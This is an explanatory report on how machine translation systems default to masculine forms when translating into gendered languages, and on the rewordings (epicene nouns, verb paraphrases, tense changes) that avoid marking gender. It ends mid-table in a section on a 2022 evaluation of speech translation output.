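# Gender-neutral wording in machine translation: synonyms, tense changes and paraphrases that avoid marking gender

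## Why does translation into some languages force a choice of gender?

Gender-neutral translation leaves a person's gender unmarked where marking it would be unnecessary or inappropriate. In machine translation, this is a problem mostly when the source language seldom shows gender and the target language shows it on many words, usually when translating English into Italian, Spanish, French, German or Greek. An English speaker can write "The workers are tired" without knowing whether the workers are men or women. An Italian translator who keeps the same sentence structure must choose between *I lavoratori sono stanchi*, for men or a mixed group, and *Le lavoratrici sono stanche*, for women. *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation* (Piergentili, 2026) points out that nothing in the English settles which one is right. Translation software usually produces the masculine.

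### Where languages put gender

Linguists classify languages by how much of their grammar marks gender. In a grammatical gender language, every noun has a gender, and related words have to match it. Italian, Spanish and French have masculine and feminine nouns; German and Greek also have neuter ones. The gender of a noun for an object, such as a spoon or a table, carries no information about the object. The gender of a noun for a person usually matches the person's gender, but neutral rewording depends on exceptions such as the Italian *persona* ("person"), which is feminine whatever the person's gender.

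English is a notional gender language. It marks gender in pronouns and possessives (he, she, his, her) and in some nouns (actor and actress, waiter and waitress), while "student", "doctor" and "tall" have one form for everybody. Swedish and Danish work in much the same way. The linguist Sally McConnell-Ginet, cited in *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), argues that "notional" is a better term than "natural gender" because the pronouns follow cultural ideas about sex and gender. Writers who use "natural gender" hold that the pronouns simply follow a person's sex.

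Finnish, Hungarian, Turkish and Basque are genderless languages, which means they have no gender agreement and use one pronoun for both "he" and "she". Speakers can still state a person's gender through vocabulary. Basque has *mutil* for "boy" and *emakume* for "woman", and *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) notes that it even has separate words for a male and a female schoolteacher. But a Basque sentence about a hairdresser has no pronoun like "she" to show a translator into Spanish which gender to use.

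The three-way division is rough. Hebrew and Arabic mark gender on verbs in ways that Italian does not, and Russian and Polish combine gender marking with grammatical case. For translation from English, the main point is that the target grammar requires information about gender that the source often lacks.

### How far one choice spreads

Agreement is the rule that articles, adjectives, pronouns and some verb forms take the gender of the noun or person they refer to. Piergentili illustrates it with the sentence "The children were considered to be astute", which has these two Italian versions:

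| | Italian |
|---|---|
| Masculine | I bambini sono stati considerati astuti |
| Feminine | Le bambine sono state considerate astute |

The article, the noun, two participles and the adjective all change with gender, and only *sono* ("are") stays the same. Replacing the noun with a neutral one would therefore still leave up to four words that mark gender.

Italian adjectives can mark gender even when a sentence has no noun. "I am happy" becomes *Io sono contento* if a man is speaking and *Io sono contenta* if a woman is, so a first-person sentence can reveal the gender of a speaker who never mentioned it. Some adjectives have the same form for men and women. Rescigno and colleagues give the examples *sensibili* ("sensitive") and *irragionevoli* ("unreasonable"). Whether Italian forces a choice in a given sentence therefore depends partly on which words the translator picks.

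A gender cue is information that settles a person's gender, such as the pronoun "she", the title "Mr", or known facts about the speaker. A translation that states a gender with no support in the source contains an unlicensed gender assumption, even if it turns out to be true. Rescigno and colleagues count a lopsided pattern across hundreds of sentences as bias, but they don't count the individual cases as errors, because a masculine translation is acceptable Italian when the English sentence leaves gender open.

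### Why the likeliest wording is masculine

A dedicated neural translation model learns from millions of sentences paired with human translations. Training adjusts the model until it gives a high probability to the reference translation, the human translation that people compare a system's output with. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, trains on far more text and learns the more general task of predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It also learns to translate, because web text includes bilingual passages. The user supplies an instruction and an English sentence, and the model continues the text with a translation.

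Both kinds of system build their output one token at a time. For a translation model the arithmetic is

P(translation | source) = P(token 1 | source) × P(token 2 | token 1, source) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2, source) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the source and everything the model has already written. In Italian, the gender often appears at the first step, in the article. Once the model has written *il*, it is by far most likely to continue with a masculine noun, then a masculine adjective. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, treat the article as the point where the gender is set. They found that the article and job noun agreed in gender in 97 to 100% of outputs.

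When the English offers no cue, the outcome depends on whether *il* or *la* is more likely. The masculine is favored for two reasons, both given by Murillo and colleagues. Men appear more often than women in the training text, and the masculine is the conventional form for people of unknown or mixed gender. This convention is called the masculine generic, and experiments show that it tends to make readers think of men. The training pair doesn't show whether a human translator wrote *il professore* because the professor was a man or because convention called for it.

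Choosing the most likely token also exaggerates any imbalance in the data. If 70% of the Italian translations of an English phrase were masculine and 30% feminine, a system that always chose the most likely form would write the masculine every time. Adding some randomness to the choice would sometimes produce the feminine, but the masculine would still be more common.

Occupational stereotypes come from the same process, since gender frequencies in the training text differ by job. If nurses there are mostly women, a system may use the feminine for "nurse" but the masculine for "doctor". *Gender Neutralization for an Inclusive Machine Translation* (Piergentili, Fucci and colleagues, 2023) gives *I dottori e le infermiere*, male doctors and female nurses, as the typical Italian translation of "The doctors and the nurses". The association can even override a cue in the source. In July 2026 ChatGPT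 translated "housekeeper" as the feminine *la governante*, although the English sentence used "he" (an example printed by Manna and colleagues).

### How strong the default is

In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) introduced Prior Bias, a direct measure of the default. They started from WinoMT, a widely used set of English template sentences that mention people by occupation and refer to one of them with "he" or "she". They replaced the pronoun with "they", so that neither gender was more correct than the other. They then had the models translate the sentences and counted how often the job noun was masculine or feminine in the output.

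In their November 2026 paper, the same team applied the measure to five language models translating into Italian, Spanish, French and German. Masculine forms made up between 69.1% and 92.8% of the job nouns, depending on the model and language. The count excludes translations in which the software detected no gender, so these percentages cover only masculine and feminine forms.

TowerPlus, a model tuned specifically for translation, was the best of the five at following gender cues, but it also had the highest masculine shares, 89.1 to 92.8%, when the source gave no cue. Given two sentences identical except for "he" and "she", it got both right in 64.3% of pairs in Italian and 87.0% in Spanish. In the team's earlier work on English to Italian, training on translation instructions had lowered the masculine share from about 85% to 75%. TowerPlus, however, had a higher masculine share in Italian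 than Gemma2, the general model from which its developers built it (89.1% against 85.7%).

In the November paper, Manna and colleagues also experimented on the models' attention heads, small components that carry information from one word to another. They ranked the heads by how strongly each linked the job noun to the pronoun, then switched off the top ones. In TowerInstruct, another translation-tuned model, disabling 4 of 1,024 heads changed the preferred Italian article from feminine to masculine in 74.3% of the "she" sentences, but from masculine to feminine in only 9.5% of the "he" sentences. In TowerPlus, the figures were lower, at 27.2% and 0.6%. The choice of the feminine therefore depends much more on information from the pronoun than the choice of the masculine does. The researchers add that other parts of the model may carry masculine information by routes they did not test.

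Real text produces a masculine skew similar to that of template sentences. Rescigno and colleagues used sentences from recorded talks, in which a linguist had marked every person whose gender the English left open. When TowerInstruct gave such a person a gender in Italian, it was masculine 215 times and feminine 35 times (86% masculine). For mBART, an older dedicated translation model, the counts were 221 and 29 (88% masculine). TowerInstruct also translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice", said to one person, with a feminine adjective in the first half and a masculine one in the second. A system that translates token by token can assign gender separately to each adjective, so the two may not match.

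These models are small by current standards. Murillo and colleagues tested larger ones from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, along with Google Translate and several Basque services. They used these systems to translate 1,827 Basque sentences about people's occupations into Spanish and French, then compared the results with employment figures for the Basque Country. Every system overused masculine forms. The worst case was "housekeeper", a job in which 96.5% of workers are women. It scored 23.4 in Spanish and 24.6 in French, on a scale where 0 means that masculine forms match the share of men in the job and 1 means that they appear twice as often as that share predicts.

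The outputs followed the labour market to some degree. The correlation between feminine forms and women's share of each job was highest for GPT-5 in Spanish, at 0.49. "Nurse" was the only occupation that several systems translated mostly with feminine forms. Stereotypes therefore affect the gender chosen for particular jobs, but the masculine default is strong enough to outweigh most of them. Even if the outputs matched the employment figures perfectly, readers could not tell from them whether the particular housekeeper in a sentence is a man or a woman.

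### What a translator could write instead

When a source sentence has no gender cues, there are more than two ways to handle gender in the translation. For example, "I like being surrounded by my friends" doesn't specify the gender of the speaker or the friends. The masculine, neomorpheme and neutral translations below are Piergentili's.

| Option | Italian |
|---|---|
| Masculine | Mi piace essere circondato dai miei amici. |
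| Feminine | Mi piace essere circondata dalle mie amiche. |
| Both forms | Mi piace essere circondato/a dai miei amici e dalle mie amiche. |
| Neomorpheme | Mi piace essere circondat\* da\* mie\* amic\*. |
| Neutral rewording | Mi piace avere persone amiche intorno a me. |

The masculine version is conventional, and the systems mostly produce it, but the source text justifies neither it nor an all-feminine version. Writing both forms, as in *I professori e le professoresse* for "the professors", makes women visible, and Italian institutional guidelines often endorse it. However, it lengthens the text, since every agreeing word may need both forms, and it still leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

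A neomorpheme is a new ending or symbol that replaces the masculine or feminine ending. Italian has several competing sets, so "a scientist", which is *uno scienziato* or *una scienziata* in standard Italian, can become *un\* scienziat\**, *unu scienziatu* or *unə scienziatə*. The schwa (ə) is a phonetic symbol for a short neutral vowel, so it has a pronunciation, unlike the asterisk. Spanish has *-e*, as in *todes* for "everyone" in place of *todos* or *todas*. These forms grew out of grassroots use, and some people choose them because they represent non-binary identities openly. They are still disputed and appear mostly in social media, informal writing and LGBTQ+ communities. One objection is that the schwa can cause trouble for screen readers.

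The rest of this report covers neutralisation, which means rewording a sentence to avoid marking gender while staying within standard vocabulary and grammar. The version in the table means roughly "I like to have people who are friends around me". *Amiche* is a feminine form, but it agrees with *persone* and so doesn't indicate the friends' gender, and the participle that marked the speaker's gender is gone. Neutralisation can be as small as replacing one noun with another. For "Your neighbors will thank you", Piergentili and colleagues propose *Il vostro vicinato vi ringrazierà*, which replaces the masculine *I vostri vicini* with a collective noun close to "neighbourhood". Such sentences are not difficult Italian, but they are rarely the most likely translation because, as Piergentili notes, there are no large collections of translations that neutralise consistently, and the translations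 that systems learn from overwhelmingly use gendered forms.

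## Which rewordings remove gender, and which parts of speech allow them?

To neutralise a sentence, a translator has to deal with every word that agrees with the person, and what works depends on the part of speech. Nouns usually have a neutral substitute, though it is often vaguer. Adjectives are less predictable, because only some have a single form for everyone. Verbs offer the most options, because most verb forms in Italian, French and Spanish don't mark gender.

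### Nine techniques from guidelines for writers

Much of the practical advice on neutral wording comes from institutional guidelines on inclusive writing. In October 2022, Piergentili and colleagues collected 30 of these guidelines, half for English and half for Italian, from bodies such as the United Nations, NATO, the European Parliament and universities. They sorted the neutral wordings into nine techniques. If a technique was usable in a language but the guidelines had no example of it, the researchers wrote one.

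| Technique | Masculine wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Epicene synonym | professore ("professor") | docente ("teacher") |
| Collective or role noun | gli studi dei professori ("the professors' offices") | gli studi del personale docente ("the teaching staff's offices") |
| Relative or indefinite pronoun | a carico del fruitore ("at the user's expense") | a carico di chi fruisce ("at the expense of whoever uses it") |
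| Omission | facilita allo studente diverse operazioni ("makes various tasks easier for the student") | facilita diverse operazioni ("makes various tasks easier") |
| Passive | Il richiedente presenta la domanda ("The applicant hands in the application") | La domanda va presentata ("The application must be handed in") |
| Imperative | Il cittadino deve allegare un documento ("The citizen must attach a document") | Allega un documento ("Attach a document") |
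| Impersonal form | Il candidato decade dal diritto ("The candidate loses the right") | Si decade dal diritto ("One loses the right") |
| Plural | A judge must certify that he… | All judges must certify that they… |
| Repetition | …by his institution | …by that manager's institution |

The last two rows are in English because these techniques don't work in Italian. English writers mostly need to remove "he" and "his". An Italian possessive agrees with the thing owned, so *la sua istituzione* already means "his institution" or "her institution", and repeating the noun doesn't make it more neutral. Making an Italian noun plural doesn't help either, because the plural article still marks gender (*i* or *le*).

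Most of the English guidelines include people who are neither men nor women, while the Italian ones tend to mention only women and men. For example, the European Parliament's guidelines refer to "achieving equality" in English but to equality "between men and women" in Italian. Much of the Italian advice is therefore about feminine job titles, such as *coordinatrice* beside *coordinatore* ("coordinator"), and Piergentili and colleagues left this advice out of their list. The rest dealt mainly with nouns in administrative prose and covered little about adjectives, pronouns and verbs, which also mark gender, so a translator of ordinary speech needs more than these nine techniques.

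### Nouns

An epicene word has the same form whatever the gender of the person it refers to. *Docente* and *insegnante*, two Italian words for "teacher", are epicene, while *maestro* and *maestra* are not. Swapping in an epicene noun is the smallest change available, but its article can still mark gender, as in *il docente* for a man and *la docente* for a woman. Piergentili gives *il docente*, used for the whole teaching body, as an example of a masculine generic. The plural can also mark gender, as with *collega* ("colleague"), which has one singular form but becomes either *colleghi* (masculine) or *colleghe* (feminine).

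Nouns with a fixed gender, such as *persona*, don't reveal the gender of the person they refer to. *Membro* ("member") is always masculine, and *matricola* ("first-year student") is always feminine. The article and adjectives agree with the noun, so their endings don't reveal the person's gender either. Collective nouns behave in the same way. *GeNRe* (2025), a system that rewrites French sentences with collective nouns, relies on these nouns having a gender unrelated to that of the group's members.

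These rewordings are usually less precise. *Il personale docente* refers to the teachers as a body, so "two of the professors disagreed" would need something longer, such as "two members of the teaching staff". Phrases built on "person" can change who is included. For "fishermen", Piergentili uses *le persone che pescavano* ("the people who were fishing") in one example and *persone che lavorano nella pesca* ("people who work in fishing") in another. The first could include people fishing for fun, and the second could include people who never go to sea. Similarly, *chi fa politica* ("those who engage in politics") can include activists as well as politicians. Context often, but not always, rules out the wrong reading. In a text about the "actors" in a process, meaning the key players, Piergentili rejected plain *persone* as too general.

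Job titles and forms of address are often easier to reword. *Direttore delle risorse umane* ("HR manager") can become *responsabile delle risorse umane*, and most readers would notice no loss. *Signora Presidente* ("Madam President") can become just *Presidente*.

Words for relatives are the hardest to make neutral. Italian has *figlio* for a son and *figlia* for a daughter, but no everyday word for someone's child of either gender. Piergentili and colleagues suggest *minore a carico* ("dependent minor"), which works on a tax form but excludes adult children, and *persona che si è concepita o adottata* ("person whom one conceived or adopted"), which hardly anyone would say about their own family. Translators writing neutral Italian versions for a test set had trouble with *figlia* and *sorella* ("sister") in four cases, and had to depart further from the original wording to solve them. The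 English specified gender in those sentences, so a real translation would have had no reason to neutralise them. The lack of a neutral word is a problem when the English has only "my child".

The German word for "child", *das Kind*, is neuter and applies to a child of any gender. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) gives "child" as an example of a word that needs neutralising in Italian but not in German.

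Researchers disagree about whether a noun with a fixed grammatical gender is truly neutral. Piergentili and colleagues treat *vicinato* ("neighbourhood") as neutral in meaning although it is formally masculine. Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, avoid the term "gender-neutral language" for Polish because *osoba* ("person") is still grammatically feminine. They accept that *osoba* doesn't indicate anyone's gender, so this disagreement is mostly about terminology. The disagreement over words for "parent" is more substantive. Wróblewska and Żuk count the masculine Polish noun *rodzic* as epicene, while Piergentili does not accept the Italian *genitore* as truly neutral because a feminine form, *genitrice*, also exists.

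### Adjectives

The simplest way to avoid marking gender on an adjective is to use a near-synonym that has the same form for both genders. *Under the Morphosyntactic Lens* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2022) compares the output of speech translation systems with human translations. For the English "happy", one Spanish output had *feliz* where the human translation had the gendered *contento* or *contenta*. Italian has a similar pair, *contento/a* and *felice*. The words aren't quite interchangeable, since *contento* is closer to "pleased" or "glad". "I'm glad you called" sounds a little more emotional with *felice*, but few readers would object.

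An adjective's ending is a rough guide to whether it is epicene, meaning that it has one form for men and women. Spanish adjectives in *-e*, such as *valiente* ("brave"), are epicene, as are Czech adjectives in *-í*. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2024), in *WMT24 Test Suite*, list both among the neutral solutions in translated dialogue. They tested 350 adjectives in English lines such as "I think I'm courageous". Some systems used a noun phrase instead of an adjective, or left the English adjective untranslated. Others used the neuter gender in Czech and Icelandic, which is ungrammatical for a person, although Dawkins and colleagues suggest that it may still be better than giving someone the wrong gender.

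If no epicene adjective fits, a phrase that doesn't mark gender may. For "innovative teachers", Piergentili replaces the masculine *innovativi* with *all'avanguardia* (literally "at the vanguard"), which never changes its form. Spanish can often use "have" with a noun. A curious man may say *soy curioso* and a curious woman *soy curiosa*, but both can say *tengo curiosidad* ("I have curiosity"). However, *soy curioso* describes the speaker's character, while *tengo curiosidad* normally means that the speaker is curious about something right now. It is therefore a good translation of "I'm curious what you think" but a poor one of "I'm a curious person". *Soy una persona curiosa* works for the second sentence because the adjective agrees with *persona*.

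### Articles and pronouns

Articles are short and easy to overlook. A linguist checking the same set of neutral Italian translations found 11 cases where the translators had neutralised other words but left a masculine article in place. Piergentili's explanation is that even native speakers may notice gender less in articles than in nouns, adjectives or participles.

In Italian, the singular "the" (*il*, *lo* or *la*) is always *l'* before a vowel, so *l'insegnante* can be a man or a woman. This works only for the singular "the", since "a teacher" is *un insegnante* for a man and *un'insegnante* for a woman. A translator can also choose a word that doesn't change with gender, such as *ogni* ("every") or *qualsiasi* ("any"), or rephrase a quantity. For "a lot of teachers", Piergentili replaces *molti insegnanti* with *un gran numero di insegnanti* ("a large number of teachers").

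Another option is to leave out the article. French speakers often do this before a profession, as in *Je suis artiste* ("I am an artist"), where *artiste* is epicene. In the speech translation study, Savoldi and colleagues accepted *C'était artiste* as a version of *C'était un artiste* ("He was an artist"). Spanish *pensionistas* ("pensioners") is also epicene, but the article in *los pensionistas* is masculine. In the 2025 study's test set, one professional translator avoided the article by translating "Pensioners are in favour" as *Hay pensionistas que están a favor* ("There are pensioners who are in favour"). This removes the gender marking, but it refers only to some pensioners rather than pensioners in general, which a reader could take as a different political claim.

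Italian and Spanish speakers normally leave out subject pronouns, so these rarely mark gender, but French needs *il* or *elle*. Italian direct-object pronouns do mark gender, with *lo* for "him" and *la* for "her". The Spanish indirect-object pronoun *le* means both "to him" and "to her". *Generating Gender Augmented Data for NLP* (2021), a study of how to switch Spanish sentences between masculine and feminine, treats such indirect-object pronouns as neutral. A translator can sometimes avoid marking gender by choosing a verb that takes an indirect object.

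The most useful Italian pronoun is *chi* ("whoever" or "those who"), which can replace many nouns for people. "The writers" becomes *chi scrive* ("those who write"). The guidelines' short examples don't show that adjectives and agreeing participles after *chi* are normally masculine, as in *chi è arrivato* ("those who have arrived"). *Chi* is therefore safest with verbs such as *scrive* or *fruisce*, which have no gendered form. For "everyone", *ogni persona* ("every person") can replace the masculine *tutti*, and any adjectives that follow will agree with *persona*.

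### Why some past tenses mark gender

Ordinary verb endings in French, Italian and Spanish show the tense and who is acting, but not the person's gender. *Je sens*, *je sentais* and *je sentirai* ("I feel", "I was feeling" and "I will feel") are the same for speakers of any gender. The past participle, a form like English "gone" or "tired", can show gender because it is partly an adjective and can take adjective endings.

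In conversation, French speakers normally describe completed events with the *passé composé*, which combines the helping verb *avoir* ("have") or *être* ("be") with a participle. *The jsRealB Text Realizer* (2020), which describes software that generates French by rule, explains that the participle agrees with the subject after *être*, but after *avoir* it agrees only with a direct object that comes earlier in the sentence. "I slept" is therefore *j'ai dormi* for everybody, while "I left" is *je suis parti* for a man and *je suis partie* for a woman.

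*Être* is the auxiliary for a fairly small group of verbs, mostly of movement and change, such as "go", "leave", "arrive", "be born" and "become", and for reflexive verbs such as *se sentir* ("to feel"). Italian *essere* is used similarly, but with some more verbs, including "be" itself, so "I have been" is *sono stato* or *sono stata*.

With *avoir*, the past participle does not agree with the subject, but it does agree with a direct object that comes before the verb. *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017) pairs *la femme qui a vu une souris* ("the woman who saw a mouse"), where *vu* is unmarked, with *la femme que votre frère a vue* ("the woman that your brother saw"), where the woman is the object and the participle takes a feminine *-e*. Similarly, "I saw you" is *je t'ai vu* to a man and *je t'ai vue* to a woman. Replacing a verb that takes *être* with one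 that takes *avoir* therefore hides the speaker's gender, but it may not hide the gender of the person addressed.

The French present and imperfect (the tense for ongoing or repeated past situations) have no participle that could agree in gender, so a change of tense can neutralise a sentence without changing its vocabulary. In the speech translation study, the human translation of "I felt really good" was *Je me suis senti vraiment bien*, with a masculine participle. One system produced *Je me sentais vraiment bien*, which is natural French and does not mark the speaker's gender.

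### What a change of tense costs

The two French sentences differ in what linguists call aspect. *Je me suis senti bien* presents the feeling as a completed event, while the imperfect *je me sentais bien* presents it as an ongoing state, without showing when it began or ended. The English simple past often doesn't mark this difference, so a French translator has to choose anyway. For "I felt really good" on its own, the imperfect is a fair choice, and Savoldi and colleagues counted it as equivalent in meaning to the reference.

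Changing the tense to avoid marking gender can be wrong in some contexts. If "When she called, I felt good" is translated with *je me suis senti bien*, it means the call made the speaker feel good. The gender-neutral *je me sentais bien* means the speaker was already feeling good when the phone rang.

The loss is larger for verbs that describe an event, because an event can't simply become a state. *Je suis arrivé à huit heures* means "I arrived at eight", but *j'arrivais à huit heures* would usually mean "I used to arrive at eight" or "I was arriving at eight". *Je tombais* means "I was falling" and leaves open whether the speaker hit the ground. In a story, completed events move the plot forward and the imperfect describes the background. If a translator put "I arrived, sat down and left" entirely into the imperfect, a single visit would sound like a habit.

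Some past tenses present an event as complete without using a participle, but they can affect the style. French has *je partis* for "I left", which today belongs to written narrative and would sound very odd in a chat message. Many southern Italians use the equivalent tense, *partii*, in conversation, but northerners mostly keep it for writing, so it might suit a novel but not a subtitle. The Spanish equivalent, *me fui*, is everyday language and doesn't change the style.

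Switching to the present tense can change the meaning. "I became a high school teacher" is *Je suis devenu professeur de lycée* for a man. *J'enseigne au lycée* ("I teach at a high school") avoids both the participle and the noun, but it omits the change of job and is false if the speaker has since retired. Changing the verb instead of the tense works better here. *J'ai commencé à enseigner au lycée* ("I began teaching at a high school") keeps the event and is also neutral, because *commencer* takes *avoir*.

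### Passive, impersonal and imperative forms

The passive removes gender when it makes a thing the subject. In *La domanda va presentata* from the table, the participle is feminine because *domanda* ("application") is feminine, and the sentence no longer mentions the applicant. This is normal style in an official form, where readers know who has to apply, but in a news report the same change could hide who did something.

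A passive with a person as its subject adds gender marking, because its participles agree with the person. "I was invited" is *sono stato invitato* or *sono stata invitata* in Italian, with two gendered words. The translator has to replace the passive here, for example with *ho ricevuto un invito* ("I received an invitation"), which is neutral and means practically the same.

Impersonal forms with *si* ("one") suit general rules, such as the table's example about losing a right, but not statements about a particular person. They also don't neutralise adjectives. "When one is tired" is *quando si è stanchi*, where the adjective has a masculine plural ending, so a translator would still need an epicene adjective or a different verb.

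Imperatives don't mark gender in Italian, French or Spanish, but they work only if the text addresses the person concerned. "The citizen must attach a document" can become "Attach a document" on a form that citizens fill in, but the imperative would make no sense in a report about citizens' duties. The Italian *allega* is also the informal "you" form, which some institutions would avoid.

### Replacing the whole verb phrase

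Often the least damaging solution is to use another verb. Piergentili gives "I have never been there" as a sentence that none of the nine techniques can neutralise. The ordinary Italian translation is *Non sono mai stato lì* or *Non sono mai stata lì*. Italian also has *Non ho mai messo piede lì*, "I have never set foot there". *Mettere* takes *avere* ("have"), so the participle *messo* doesn't agree with the speaker. The idiom is more emphatic than the English, but few people would mind in casual speech.

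Another of Piergentili's examples combines this with changes to the nouns. The English is "Several fishermen have joined with the politicians in Belgrade".

| | Italian |
|---|---|
| Masculine | A Belgrado, molti pescatori si sono schierati dalla parte dei politici. |
| Neutral | A Belgrado, molte persone che lavorano nella pesca hanno preso le parti di chi fa politica. |

In the masculine version, *si sono schierati* ("have lined up") is a reflexive verb with *essere*, so the participle agrees with the fishermen. *Hanno preso le parti* ("have taken the side") uses *avere* and would be neutral with any subject. The translator didn't strictly need this change here, because with *persone* as the subject, the reflexive verb would be *si sono schierate*, whose feminine ending only reflects the grammatical gender of *persone*. The change would have been essential if the subject were an epicene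 noun instead.

Verb paraphrases can replace nouns and adjectives too. *Mi fa piacere* ("it gives me pleasure") can stand for *sono contento* ("I'm glad"), and "she is a teacher" can become "she teaches". Savoldi and colleagues found that systems neutralised other parts of speech most often by paraphrasing with verbs. These paraphrases are useful because a verb in the present tense or with the auxiliary "have" doesn't agree with its subject in gender.

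### When one replacement isn't enough

Piergentili and colleagues use *Il professore è tenuto a rispondere* ("The professor must answer") to show how agreement can undo a single replacement. Replacing the noun gives *L'insegnante è tenuto a rispondere*. The noun is now epicene and the elided article no longer marks gender, but *tenuto* ("obliged") is still masculine. This partial neutralisation may even draw more attention to the gender, since *tenuto* is now the only word that shows it.

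Several rewordings remove the remaining gender marking. *L'insegnante deve rispondere* uses the ordinary verb for "must", which has no participle, and is as short as the original. *Il personale docente è tenuto a rispondere* keeps *tenuto*, which now agrees with *personale*, but it refers to the whole teaching staff instead of one professor. *La persona che insegna è tenuta a rispondere* still refers to one person but sounds clumsy. The first version, which changes the verb, is clearly the best.

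A sentence that mentions two people or groups needs more rewording. In *Mi piace essere circondato dai miei amici*, the masculine version of "I like being surrounded by my friends", both *circondato* and *dai miei amici* have to be replaced. Replacing only *dai miei amici* produces *Mi piace essere circondato da persone amiche*, in which *circondato* still marks the speaker as male.

Besides the neutral version shown earlier, Piergentili gives a longer one:

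| Length | Italian | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 words | Mi piace avere persone amiche intorno a me. | It pleases me to have people around me who are friends. |
| 13 words | Mi piace che intorno a me siano presenti persone che considero mie amiche. | It pleases me that there are people around me whom I consider my friends. |

Both versions replace "being surrounded" with a phrase about people being around the speaker. The shorter version is one word longer than the masculine sentence. It drops "my", and *persone amiche* is a less common way to say "friends" than *amici*. The longer version restores "my" but adds "consider", which might cast doubt on the friendship. It also puts the feminine *mie amiche* at the end, separated from *persone*, so a quick reader might take it to mean female friends. The extra length adds little accuracy. The guidelines also favour replacing short segments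 where possible, because the result is more fluent.

### How the options differ between languages

Changing a completed past to an ongoing past removes gender marking only in some languages, as comparing "I left" with "I was leaving" shows. Where two forms appear, the first is for a man and the second for a woman.

| Language | "I left" | "I was leaving" |
|---|---|---|
| French | Je suis parti / partie | Je partais |
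| Italian | Sono partito / partita | Partivo |
| Spanish | Me he ido | Me iba |
| German | Ich bin gegangen | (no separate tense) |
| Greek | Έφυγα | Έφευγα |
| Polish | Wyszedłem / wyszłam | Wychodziłem / wychodziłam |

Spanish perfect tenses always use *haber* ("have"), and the participle after it never changes, so a Spanish translator can write "I have left" or "I have never been there" without marking gender. Savoldi and colleagues (2022) labelled about 2,000 gender-marked words in each of three sets of human translations of TED talks, in Italian, French and Spanish. Verbs accounted for 31% of these words in Italian and 26% in French, but only 5% in Spanish, which had more gendered nouns and adjectives instead. A second participle does still mark gender in Spanish, so "I have been invited" is either *he sido invitado* or *he sido invitada*.

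German has less to neutralise in verbs and adjectives. *Ich bin gegangen* ("I left") uses "be", as French does, but the German participle doesn't agree with the subject. Adjectives after "be" don't agree either, so *ich bin müde* ("I am tired") is the same for everybody. Nouns, articles and pronouns are harder. The plural helps, unlike in Italian, because the plural article *die* is the same for all genders. *Die Studierenden*, literally "the people studying", can therefore replace the masculine *die Studenten* ("the students") without marking gender. The singular does mark it, as *der Studierende* (masculine) or *die Studierende* (feminine). A neuter noun avoids this. One translator in the 2025 test set replaced the word for "Commissioner" with *Kommissionsmitglied* ("Commission member"), which takes the pronoun *es* ("it").

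The Greek word for "individual", *άτομο*, is neuter. For "pensioners", the Greek translator wrote *τα συνταξιοδοτημένα άτομα* ("the retired individuals"), the German one *die Menschen in Rente* ("the people in retirement"), and the Italian one *le persone pensionate* ("the retired people"). Greek finite verbs don't mark gender, but participles do, so "I am tired" is *είμαι κουρασμένος* for a man and *είμαι κουρασμένη* for a woman. In 1,500 parliamentary sentences per language, Savoldi and colleagues counted 802 different gendered words in Italian and 743 in Greek, compared with 644 in Spanish and 613 in German. They attribute the higher Italian and Greek counts to gender marking on verbal forms.

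Even within one language, translators rarely agree on a neutral wording. In the same project, three professional translators for each language neutralised the same 200 sentences. Their wordings were identical in 9.3% of cases in German, 11% in Spanish, 13.5% in Italian and 14.9% in Greek.

Polish is the hardest of these languages for verbs because every ordinary past-tense form marks gender, including in the first person. "I felt good" is *czułem się dobrze* for a man and *czułam się dobrze* for a woman. These are already ongoing forms, so switching to the ongoing form, as in French, doesn't remove the gender marking. In the plural, Wróblewska and Żuk give *szli* for "they walked" when the group includes men and *szły* when it doesn't. The present tense is neutral, and so is the future if the writer uses an infinitive: *będę czytać* ("I will read") instead of *będę czytał* or *będę czytała*.

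Polish has an impersonal past form, such as *powiedziano* ("it was said"), but it removes the speaker along with the gender, so it can't translate "I said". The writer can instead use a noun with a fixed grammatical gender as the subject. *Osoby uczestniczące w spotkaniu* ("persons participating in the meeting") replaces the masculine *uczestnicy spotkania* ("meeting participants"), and the verb agrees with *osoby*. Wróblewska and Żuk recommend such phrases for forms, official documents and legal acts. For speeches, stories and journalism, they list only wordings that show both genders.

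Their annotators, who rewrote Polish texts by hand and could choose either approach, mostly used both the masculine and feminine forms, as in *pacjenci i pacjentki* ("male and female patients"). Such pairs made up nearly 78% of the changes, and neutral wordings and single feminine forms made up the rest. The annotators favoured pairs partly because they wanted to make women visible as well as avoid the masculine generic, but also because Polish grammar allows fewer neutral wordings than Italian or Spanish.

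## How often do systems use neutral wording without being asked?

Translation systems sometimes leave a person's gender unmarked without being asked, and how often they do so depends on the language and the kind of word. In English-to-German tests, neutral forms made up at most 2% of translations for singular nouns translated on their own, but about 15% for plural nouns in running text. For Italian, French and Spanish, the evidence comes mainly from researchers who checked speech translation output by hand. They found plenty of neutral wording, especially in place of gendered verbs, but didn't publish an exact share.

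### The 2022 hand check

The largest of these checks is in Savoldi and colleagues' speech translation study. Their systems translated English audio from TED talks directly into Italian, French or Spanish text. The test set, MuST-SHE, contains the human translations mentioned earlier, in which gender-marked words are labelled.

A program searched the system's output for the masculine and feminine forms of each labelled word. If the human translation had *contento* and the system wrote *contenta*, the program could score the gender. If the system wrote *felice*, the program had nothing to score and counted *contento* as out of coverage.

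The two systems checked by hand produced 64 to 65% of the labelled words in Spanish, 56% in French and 53% in Italian. Articles, pronouns and other function words appeared 74 to 81% of the time, but nouns, verbs and descriptive adjectives only 44 to 59%, because a translator has more ways to replace them. In total, more than 5,000 labelled words, about 42%, were missing from the translations. Six master's students in linguistics and translation, two per language, read all the missing words and sorted them into five groups.

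| Group | English | Human translation | System output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Robert became fearful and withdrawn | Robert divenne timoroso e riservato | Robert diventò timore e con John |
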